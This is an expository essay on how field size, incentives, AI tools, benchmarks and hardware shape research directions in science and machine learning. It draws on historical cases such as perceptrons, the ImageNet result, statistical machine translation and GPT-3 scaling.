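A field's size can also make it hard to change. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, across 241 subjects. For each subject and year, it compared the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers with the next year's ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The correlation was about 0.25 in subjects that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those that published 100,000.

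Electrical engineering shows the same thing within one subject. When the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%, and the bottom half's share had fallen from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. New papers were also less likely to replace old ones in larger subjects. Chu and Evans counted a paper as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without citing the work it was based on. About 49% of papers were disruptive in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in subjects with 100,000.

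Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new work by relating it to papers everyone knows, so an idea that fits none of them gets less attention. They also suggest that many new ideas arriving together crowd each other out. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they consider a field's age as another explanation. Young fields might try many directions, settle on a productive one, and then grow because of it, so the settled canon would have made the field large. They found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but could not rule out other causes.

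A field can also change while its most-cited papers stay the same. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has been the same since 1982, yet few people would say the field has stagnated. That paper describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. Authors often cite a paper because they used a tool it describes, and such citations reveal little about what they believe.

Rewards for individual scientists push in the same direction. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, built a network from 6.5 million biomedical abstracts by linking any two chemicals that appeared in the same abstract. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links that scientists published repeated an earlier one, 12.4% joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network. These shares hardly changed, even though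 untried pairs outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008. Most of the untried pairs are surely worthless, but the number of good ones very likely grew too.

Papers that only repeated known links between chemicals received 8.38 citations on average in their first three years. Papers with a new link between known chemicals received 11.00, and papers with a new chemical received 12.90. If a safe project, one that only repeats known links, leads to a publication 80% of the time, its expected reward is 6.7 citations. To match that, a project on a new link would need to succeed 61% of the time, and one on a new chemical 52%. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed so often. If they are right, a scientist who wants citations would do better to choose safe projects.

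The models of Kitcher and Strevens showed that competition for credit can spread researchers across methods. These figures suggest that, at least in biomedicine, ordinary credit is too small to do this. Foster and colleagues think the hope of exceptional recognition explains why anyone takes the risk. They found that winners of 137 prizes had published more new links and new chemicals than typical scientists. However, prizes go to people whose risky projects succeeded, and the failed projects are missing from the data because they led to no paper.

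### AI tools and narrower research

Scientists in many fields now use AI, which gives them a new reason to choose similar problems. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from older statistical learning to chatbots, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

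Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that places papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space. For each batch of papers, they measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without responding to each other's results.

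The advantage to individuals may partly reflect who chooses to use AI. It persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause. The narrowing is small, and it is a difference between AI papers and other papers. Science as a whole would become narrower if scientists wrote AI papers instead of more varied work, but it could cover as much ground as before if they wrote them in addition to their other work.

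AI tools can also broaden research. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which researchers previously had to find by slow experiments. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions almost at once. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown shapes then grew by 15–40% relative to research on other proteins. It found no such shift in early drug development.

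The two results are compatible. Hao and colleagues found that AI work concentrates in areas with plentiful data, and AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. Whether a tool narrows a science's focus may depend on whether it helps people analyse the data they already have or gives them something new to study.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, distinguish two kinds of sameness. In a "monoculture of knowers", research reflects a single standpoint, because the researchers are alike or because they rely on AI tools that mostly express their makers' outlook. In a "monoculture of knowing", researchers prefer one way of asking and answering questions. For example, when social scientists moved their studies online, they relied more on questionnaires, which are easier to run on a website, and less on observing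 behaviour. Messeri and Crockett warn that researchers in such a field may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. They argue that these risks exist but do not measure how common they are.

### What carries over to machine learning

Machine learning resembles Kuhn's normal science. Students learn it by reproducing standard results on standard tasks, and agreement about what to measure lets thousands of people make small improvements that add up. But its researchers are committed to a recipe, "train a larger network on more data", rather than a theory. Astronomers could see that something was wrong when Mercury wasn't where Newton's theory predicted, whereas machine learning researchers can always try more data or better settings when the recipe disappoints. A crisis would therefore be more likely to begin with a better rival method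 than with a failed prediction.

Easy replication is machine learning's main protection, because the experimenter's regress hardly arises when anyone can rerun a test on a small model and both sides accept the score. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a post on the blog Information Processing, names deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, as an exception to Chu and Evans's argument, on the grounds that tools which individuals or small laboratories can easily validate may still spread fast through a large field.

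This matters because artificial intelligence is a large field. It was already among the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, which end in 2014. A large field probably hinders an idea less if the idea can raise a score within a month than if it needs five years of work first.

The protection is weaker for large-scale tests that few organisations can afford. If a new design does poorly in one, its supporters can blame the settings, much as Weber blamed other people's detectors, and only another expensive attempt would show who was right. The core set for such a question consists of people at a few companies, which may not publish their results. A sociologist could interview Weber's critics and read their papers, but an outsider often can't do the same with researchers at these companies.

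Fast publication exposes errors quickly, but it also makes copying easier. In the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, teams that copied successful neighbours more often improved faster at first but explored less in the long run. Zollman found a similar pattern in groups that share every result.

It is less clear whether famous researchers in machine learning deter outsiders, as they do in the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues studied fields made up of small, fairly independent groups, but they expect insiders to have an advantage in taking over where research needs costly, specialised equipment. Work on the largest AI models needs such equipment, though small-scale research mostly does not. They also leave open whether their results apply to industry, where market signals influence what people work on. A company whose models are worse than its rivals' loses customers, whereas biomedical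 subfields have no equally quick check. But customers compare the products on sale today, so the market does little to test a design that nobody has built at full scale.

Messeri and Crockett's distinction also applies to surveys of machine-learning researchers. Respondents from dozens of countries may differ in background and outlook but still have learned from the same model problems, so their variety does little to make their agreement about untried methods more reliable. None of the large studies above checked whether scientists' beliefs were true or their forecasts accurate, so they give no reason to think that researchers' predicted dates for future AI are too early or too late.

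## Cases from AI's history in which the majority view was tested

AI has been a research field for about seventy years, long enough to see whether some of its widely held views were right. In each of the four cases below, most researchers expected little from a method that later became standard. Nobody polled them at the time, so historians infer the majority view from grants, rejected papers and recollections.

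### Perceptrons

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, built one called the perceptron, which learned to classify images. By the early 1970s most AI researchers considered neural networks a dead end. They preferred symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

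The usual reason was *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematics book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT. They proved that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot do certain simple tasks. The smallest example is exclusive-or, answering "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and should output "yes" only when exactly one is on. It multiplies the inputs by weights a and b, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold t. When only one input is on, the total is a or b, so both a and b must be greater than t. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the output must be "no", so t is at least 0. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also outputs "yes" when both inputs are on. No choice of weights avoids this error. A second layer solves the problem. One unit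 outputs "yes" when at least one input is on, another does so when both are on, and a final unit outputs "yes" when only the first of these does.

Minsky and Papert's main results concerned tasks on larger images, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, explains their proof for a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small patch. The proof starts with a long figure in two pieces. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both separates them again. No detector covers both ends, so the effects of the two changes on the perceptron's total simply add up. If each change alone raises the total above the threshold, both together raise it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected, which is the same problem it has with exclusive-or.

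These proofs were sound, but they covered only networks with one layer. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers was "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Many readers took the book as proof against neural networks in general. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, blamed this reading on AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism that explains all intelligence, which led them to ask only whether networks were good or bad. But he also admitted that he and Minsky were motivated partly by a belief that misguided practical uses of networks were wasting money and effort.

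Neural-network researchers replied that they already knew about these limits. Rosenblatt had written about the difficulty with connected figures many times. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, called the single-layer machine a "temporary handhold" on the way to better ones. Block also argued that failure to tell odd from even was a strange objection to a model of human perception, since people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots.

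Few people were left to press these arguments. Olazaran found that one leading group had moved into signal processing and another had dropped the subject in 1966, when its funding ran out. Rosenblatt's main supporter, the Office of Naval Research, made grants of around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could give millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Because the technical results could be interpreted in more than one way, Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the verdict against neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, including its authority and its system for allocating resources.

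This account of how the argument ended is convincing, but the technical problem was also serious. Nobody had a good way to train a network with several layers. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt while at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. Researchers were right that existing networks could do little, but they had much less evidence about what networks with several layers could do.

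The evidence shifted against the majority view in 1986, 17 years after the book, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation. This method works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then adjusts every weight slightly. One small network learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training cycles. The delay was partly due to researchers overlooking earlier work. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) note in *Neurons Spike Back* that others had formulated the same method in 1970 and 1974.

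### The return of neural networks

The revival of the 1980s faded, and by 2000 most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods, especially the support-vector machine, which separates two categories by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Most computer-vision researchers believed that someone who understood the task had to design a vision system by hand.

Researchers had good reasons to prefer support-vector machines to neural networks. Training a support-vector machine is a convex problem, so reducing the error step by step leads to the best solution. With a neural network, the same process can get stuck at a worse one. Support-vector machines also worked very well on the small datasets of the time. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only five laboratories in the world knew how to get neural networks to work.

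From 1995 to 2007, conferences often rejected papers on neural networks and institutions rarely supported them. A small group around Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on them with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. When the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) rejected their papers in 2007, they held their own meeting at a hotel in Vancouver and took participants there by road. In a talk there titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun argued that if a method worked without a theoretical guarantee, researchers needed a better theory rather than a different method.

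Supporters of neural networks won the argument in October 2012, at an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from about 1.2 million examples. They could make five guesses for each photograph, and the judges counted an error if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new prologue, reports that the trio's network had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. All the entrants faced the same test, so rivals could not easily dismiss the difference.

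"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" describes a network with 60 million parameters that took five or six days to train on two graphics processors. Its basic design was much older. Someone who was in the room recalled that Li Fei-Fei, the computer scientist behind ImageNet, asked Yann LeCun whether such models differed from those of the 1980s, and that he said they were exactly the same.

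The contest took place about 17 years after the lean period began. Krizhevsky and colleagues think that networks with many layers had disappointed people earlier because they needed far more labelled data and computing power. If so, the majority around 2000 had again described existing systems fairly well, but wrongly assumed that the same ranking of methods would hold with a hundred times as much data. They could not easily have tested this because nobody had collected that much data. However, this account comes largely from the winning side. Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the contest, and Cardon and colleagues relied on interviews with people who had taken part in the revival. Supporters of the defeated methods might remember more good arguments for them.

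### From rules to statistics

In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers tried to translate Russian into English with dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. The American agencies that paid for this work asked a committee led by John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, to assess it. After the committee reported in 1966, most researchers regarded machine translation as hopeless. Those who thought computers could handle language at all expected progress to come from linguistic theory.

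The committee, known as ALPAC (1966), found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any. In one test, people who read physics texts in raw computer translation were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. There was also no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

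The effect on opinion was strong. In a news report for *Science*, Nelson (1967) suggested that the committee might give machine translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Pierce made a similar attack on speech recognition in 1969. In an obituary of the speech researcher Fred Jelinek, the linguist Mark Liberman (2010) writes that these two interventions halted most American research in both areas. Pierce held that engineering before the basic science was ready wasted time and money.

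Jelinek led a team at IBM that took a different approach from 1972. The team did not try to write down how language works. They counted which words tended to follow which in large collections of text, and used the counts to choose among possible transcriptions of a recording. Later IBM did the same for translation, learning from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. For a French sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

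P(e) × P(f | e)

where P(e) is how likely anyone is to write e in English, and P(f | e) is how likely f is as a translation of it. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Suppose that "lawyer" becomes "avocat" 60% of the time and "avocado" does so 90% of the time, but "the lawyer objected" is 1,000 times as common in English as "the avocado objected". The product then favours the lawyer by 667 to 1, and nobody has had to write a rule about courtrooms.

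Many linguists disliked this. In 1988, an anonymous reviewer of an IBM conference paper on translation objected that "the crude force of computers is not science". In American government tests in the early 1990s, IBM's system wrote more fluent English than Systran, a leading rule-based system, but conveyed the meaning less well.

Statistical methods gained acceptance gradually, without a single decisive result. They had become standard in speech recognition by the end of the 1980s, after about 15 years, but took longer in translation. Google replaced Systran with a statistical system in its free translation service in 2007, and began replacing that system with neural networks in 2016. The dissenters could also be slow to accept other people's new ideas. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, a former colleague recalls that Jelinek was initially sceptical of a new speech recognition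 technique that he later praised.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, judges the committee fairly favorably. He thinks its members were right that the translations were poor and that translators needed better tools. But they considered only what the American government needed, and ignored business and other languages. They also made later systems look worse by comparing them with a 1954 demonstration designed to translate a few chosen sentences. He adds that people exaggerate the report's effect, because one of the largest projects had already lost its funding in 1963 and others continued into the 1970s.

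Pierce's committee was mainly judging the rule-based systems that existed, and it was right to doubt that more money would soon make them useful. Readers were wrong to treat this as a verdict on every future method. In a letter with the report, Pierce supported more research on computers and language, and warned that small experiments had been deceptive. Pierce thought the real problems appeared only when the grammar, dictionary and collection of text exceeded a certain size.

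### Scaling language models

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. In 2019 most researchers trained a large model as a starting point, then adapted it to each task with thousands of labelled examples. Several companies were already building bigger models, and Microsoft had one with 17 billion parameters by February 2020. Few people outside OpenAI seem to have expected a bigger model to pick up new tasks without being adapted to them. No survey from before 2020 establishes how few, so the evidence is mainly what researchers published and what surprised them.

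Their doubts were understandable. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, often drifted off topic and got simple sums wrong. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller also argued on principle that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside the text. They tested GPT-2 on three plus five and argued that no model of this kind could solve such problems. Their paper won an award at the field's main conference that July.

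In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell smoothly as the model grew. If data and computing power were plentiful, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the loss by about 16%, and a hundred times as many cut it by about 30%. But the formula did not predict what a model with 30% less loss would be able to do.

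OpenAI found out by building GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Users could show it a few examples of a task in their prompt, and it would often complete the next one correctly with no further training. In the May 2020 paper that introduced it, GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition problem correctly, while a version with 13 billion parameters answered only about half of the two-digit problems. The prediction about arithmetic had therefore failed two months before Bender and Koller received their award, although their wider claim about meaning does not depend on arithmetic.

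GPT-3 did not convince everyone at first. It did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers warned that the method might be nearing its limits. LeCun, whose own methods the field had once dismissed, wrote in October 2020 that some people had completely unrealistic expectations of such models. Opinion still shifted much faster than in the earlier cases, and by 2023, about three years after GPT-3, large general-purpose language models had become the main line of AI research. It is harder to say how much of the later progress came from size, because developers also trained models with rewards, let them compute for longer when answering, and added software for agents.

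### "The Bitter Lesson"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton offered a single explanation for cases like these in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). In Sutton's account, researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, a breakthrough eventually comes from a simpler method that makes better use of it, through search or learning. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Krizhevsky and colleagues had reached a narrower conclusion, that with enough data and computation "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks that combine many unreliable clues.

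The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He argued that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved to a different part of the work, because people still chose the data and designed the networks. The ImageNet winner supports this argument. It used a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over a picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that this design builds in "strong and mostly correct assumptions" about images, which reduce the number of connections and make the network easier to train.

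Sutton also gives no date for his claim about what works "ultimately", so if a hand-designed method is winning today, a supporter can always reply that computers are not yet fast enough. People disagree, too, about which methods fit the lesson. Many researchers see large language models as its best confirmation, but Sutton expressed doubt about this in 2025 because the models learn by imitating what people have written and not from their own experience. The essay seems a good description of several important episodes and a useful warning to anyone about to spend years writing rules. It is much less help in choosing among methods that can all take advantage of more computing power.

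### Dissenters who were wrong, and programmes that failed

People retell these four stories partly because the minority won, but plenty of dissenters were mistaken. In 1961, for example, the librarian Mortimer Taube published an attack on the idea of machine intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, describes Taube's main argument as an appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal mathematical systems. Taube seems never to have explained why the theorem would restrict machines but not human brains. He also appeared to argue that machines could not learn, while admitting that some programs had already learned to play games such as draughts.

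The best-known failed programme is Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan, announced in 1981, to build intelligent computers. Its designers chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules, and developed special machines to run it. The plan alarmed other countries. American companies set up a research consortium called MCC, and Britain restored AI funding it had cut in the 1970s. The project had spent more than $400 million by the time it wound down in 1992. It had produced working machines and trained many researchers, but ordinary computers had improved quickly in the meantime, and hardly anyone wanted its software. The project's designers correctly expected AI to need hardware that performs many operations at once, but they had not planned for neural networks, which ended up using it.

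MCC was also the first home of Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project, started in 1984, to write down human common sense by hand. Lenat worked on it until 2023, long after most of the field had moved to statistical methods. The team entered millions of facts and rules, and Cyc had some commercial uses, but it never gained the general abilities Lenat hoped for. Lenat was as stubborn as Hinton and had comparable reasons for thinking the majority had given up too early.

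Experienced researchers were sometimes right to doubt the enthusiasts. Expert systems, programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists, were a booming business in 1984. At a conference that year, senior researchers warned that expectations were too high and might lead to what they called an "AI winter". The market then collapsed. Cardon and colleagues mention that companies had been selling the systems with very expensive specialised computers, just as personal computers were becoming popular.

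### Hubert Dreyfus

The case of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is harder to classify. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for RAND, he argued that AI researchers were mistaking early successes for steps towards general intelligence, like someone who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. People solve problems partly by sensing what is relevant in a situation, and he thought programmers could not capture this in explicit rules.

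Muehlhauser initially suspected that Dreyfus's critics were right, but changed his mind after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report. Its criticisms of 1960s methods now look largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely responded to it at the time, and their responses often misrepresented it in ways that anyone with a copy could have detected. Muehlhauser admits that this judgement benefits from hindsight. In 1965 a sensible reader might have ignored a philosopher criticising famous computer scientists, or assumed that he had made a technical mistake that only specialists could see.

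Dreyfus's careless writing made the report easier to dismiss. The report often calls something impossible for a "digital computer" when Dreyfus meant impossible with the programming methods of the day. In 1967 an MIT chess program beat Dreyfus, which delighted AI researchers, although the report had mainly criticised the programs that existed when Dreyfus wrote it.

Dreyfus understood why those methods would fail, but this gave him little guidance about what their replacements could do. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he argued that a neural network would have to have needs, emotions and a body like ours to generalise as people do. Language models now handle an enormous range of unfamiliar questions without a body. A defender could reply that the models pick up some bodily experience second-hand, from text written by people who have bodies. Even so, few readers of the argument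 in 1992 would have expected a machine to do so much by learning from text.

### Why these cases give no base rate

The four cases do not show that AI researchers are usually wrong about the methods they reject. To know how often they are wrong, one would need to count all the methods that most researchers dismissed, but very few people write histories of the methods that deserved rejection. Suppose a field rejects 1,000 ideas over fifty years and 20 of them later succeed. Historians tell the stories of 15 of the successes and five of the failures. Someone who reads all 20 stories will find that the dissenters were right 75% of the time, when the true figure is 2%.

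The historical literature is also thin. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog reviewed many works on the history of machine learning. They argue that such histories could be of practical help to people in the field, but that existing ones do not yet do this well.

The cases are also not independent. The perceptron dispute, the 2012 ImageNet result and GPT-3 all belong to the history of neural networks. Hinton took part in both the 1986 revival and the 2012 contest, and Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the ImageNet winner, co-founded OpenAI and worked on GPT-3. In all four cases, faster computers and larger collections of data helped the minority. The cases may therefore amount to a single surprise about the value of computing power, which would be little evidence of how researchers judge ideas that don't depend on it.

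These cases show that a large majority of competent researchers can reject a good method for 15 years or more. In each case the majority was mostly right about what existing systems could do, but wrongly extended that judgement to systems with better training methods, more data or more computing power.

Both sides of today's argument about scaling can cite this history. Supporters point out that most of the field once rejected neural networks, and critics point out that they are in the minority now. Neither comparison shows who is right, because being in the minority did not make Taube or Lenat right.

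A fair count of the majority's mistakes would have to start from opinions recorded before anyone knew the results. Someone could list every method that reviewers and textbooks described as unpromising in a given year, such as 1990, and find out what became of each. The count would probably still be too low, because methods that nobody has tested on a large scale would be counted as ones the majority was right to reject.

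## How benchmarks, hardware and funding shape the questions machine learning asks

The 2012 ImageNet contest changed minds quickly because computer-vision researchers already agreed on what counted as winning. For most of AI's first thirty years, researchers had argued about whether a machine should reason, learn or imitate the brain, with no common way to tell who was making progress. Shared tests later settled many of these arguments, but they also made some kinds of research easier to publish and fund than others.

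### How a funder's test became the field's standard

ARPA, which paid for much of the early research, hardly checked the results at first. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing programme in the early 1960s, believed in funding people rather than projects, and MIT received $2.2 million in 1963. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on interviews, archives and publication counts, reports that by the 1980s this approach had led to the agency's managers judging work by whether speakers seemed nervous and how other grant holders reacted. The managers often lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work itself, and the researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them.

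In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the agency (by then called DARPA), proposed a speech recognition contest. DARPA would choose the task, and each team would write a program to transcribe recordings it had not processed before. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

The first contest, in 1987, was between a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical program from the company BBN, of a kind that some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved. Five more teams joined the next year, and it won easily. Counting correct words was a crude measure, because it treated missing "the" and missing "not" as equal errors, but it settled a dispute in two years that researchers had failed to settle by argument.

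Other areas of AI copied the idea. In the late 1980s David Aha, then a graduate student, began putting datasets online for anyone to download, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Conferences started running contests without DARPA. Koch and Peterson found that a top score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine-learning conferences. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) call it the field's "iron rule" that a new method has to beat the best previous score on a relevant benchmark.

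### From a score to the next project

A researcher can show that a new method works by scoring it on a dataset where rival methods already have scores. A new dataset, however well it suits the problem, has no earlier scores to compare with, so reviewers ask for the familiar one. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues write in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that every machine-learning researcher will eventually get a review complaining that a paper left out some dataset or did not have the best score on another.

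Researchers expect such reviews and choose their next project accordingly. The easiest way to get a top score is usually to improve one part of the current best method, whose code is often free to download. A very different method has to compete immediately with one that hundreds of people have already tuned. If it loses by two points, it may never get the tuning that would show whether it could win. Researchers can therefore keep working on the leading method even if none of them believes it is the best in the long run.

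The choice of what to measure also shapes what researchers work on. In the 1990s, many papers included a "learning curve", a graph of a program's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from. These graphs showed when a method did well with few examples, even if another method overtook it with more. Koch and Peterson note that tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these curves. Such tables don't show how well a method learns from little data, so researchers have less reason to work on improving that.

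Large neural networks made benchmark scores even more important. Nobody can tell from a network's billions of weights how it reaches an answer, so reviewers can't easily judge it by its design. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper on the same history, describes this as a symbiosis. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks are good at, and large networks are hard to evaluate without benchmarks.

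In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how far researchers had settled on the same datasets in 133 areas of research, such as face recognition, listed in Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers. For each area they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A coefficient of 0 means that researchers used all the datasets equally often, and 1 means that they used only one. The typical area reached 0.60 in 2020, the same figure as an area whose five datasets were used 11, 5, 2, 1 and 1 times. After allowing for each area's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

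Just twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded dataset uses. Researchers also often used data collected for another purpose. For example, only about 7% of the papers on generating images used datasets made for that task.

Some concentration is useful, because a benchmark that only one group uses can't be used to compare methods across groups. The trend was also weaker in language research, where people made and used more of their own datasets. These figures describe the years before chatbots, when most researchers could still train a competitive model themselves. More recent complaints are about scale. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position*, a paper at this year's ICML conference, that reviewers treat large models and elaborate experiments as signs of depth, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. Diaz-Rodriguez does not count how often this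 happens.

### The benchmark lottery

Many benchmarks now average scores across several tasks, so somebody has to decide which tasks to include. This decision can reverse a ranking even if the methods stay the same.

| Task | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Telling whether a review is favourable | 90 | 80 |
| Answering questions about a paragraph | 85 | 78 |
| Following a long document | 60 | 70 |
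| Solving arithmetic problems in words | 55 | 66 |
| Average | 72.5 | 73.5 |

Method B wins by one point. If the designers had left out arithmetic, perhaps because they thought of it as a separate subject, A would have won 78.3 to 76.0. If they had kept arithmetic and left out the reviews, B would have won 71.3 to 66.7. Researchers will build on whichever method wins, and a year later it will probably be further ahead because of their work.

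Dehghani and colleagues call this the benchmark lottery and show that it happens with real benchmarks. They took the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding with eight tasks, and ranked the models on every possible set of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 sets. On another benchmark, for models that read long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks that they examined separately. Leaving out a single task could put a different model on top.

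Most of the SuperGLUE models were variations on similar designs, so small changes unsurprisingly reordered them. The 2012 ImageNet winner led by almost 11 percentage points, and swapping a few photographs could not have reversed that. The lottery is more worrying when the tasks favour one family of methods over another. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involved comparing two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues think this gave an advantage to designs that could compare the texts directly, and that other equally sensible tasks might have encouraged different designs. They also found that all the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to general-purpose language models of this kind used GLUE.

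The problem has carried over to tests of AI agents, which are expensive because each task can take many steps, so developers would like to run only some of the tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares the rankings from such shortened tests with the full rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is the same. With randomly chosen tasks, the correlation could fall as low as 0.54. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty gave an average of 0.94 and a worst case of 0.87. Careful task selection can therefore avoid much of the lottery, at least when the aim is to reproduce a longer test, but it cannot show whether the longer test had the right tasks in it.

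Even a reliable benchmark score supports only a narrow conclusion. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score can be used to predict how a model will do on new data of the same kind if the test examples are independent of the model, drawn at random from the same source as the new data, and numerous enough. A claim that the field is getting better at recognising images in general needs further evidence, such as results on other collections of images.

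Users in other fields sometimes skip this step. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) revisited an earlier study that had used an older, more easily understood method to predict facts about applicants from 238,892 college admissions essays. Newer methods did not meaningfully improve on it.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main modern example is the graphics processor (GPU).

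An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores suited to long chains of different instructions. A GPU has thousands of simpler units that do the same arithmetic at the same time. Engineers designed it that way for video games, which calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. Neural networks happen to need similar arithmetic. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units requires a million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another. A program that reasons through a chain of rules gains much less from a GPU, because each step may depend on the one before.

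Hooker describes a 2012 project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. This was possible because another industry had made suitable hardware cheap, not because neural networks had become a better idea.

GPUs also influenced which neural networks people built. Until about 2017, most language researchers used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. Google researchers then introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, which compares every word with every other. Doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 words raises the number of comparisons from about one million to about four million, but only doubles a recurrent network's work. However, a recurrent network must finish each word before starting the next, while a transformer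 in training can make its comparisons all at once. On a GPU, the transformer can therefore finish sooner despite doing more arithmetic. On a machine with one very fast core, the recurrent network might have looked like the better design.

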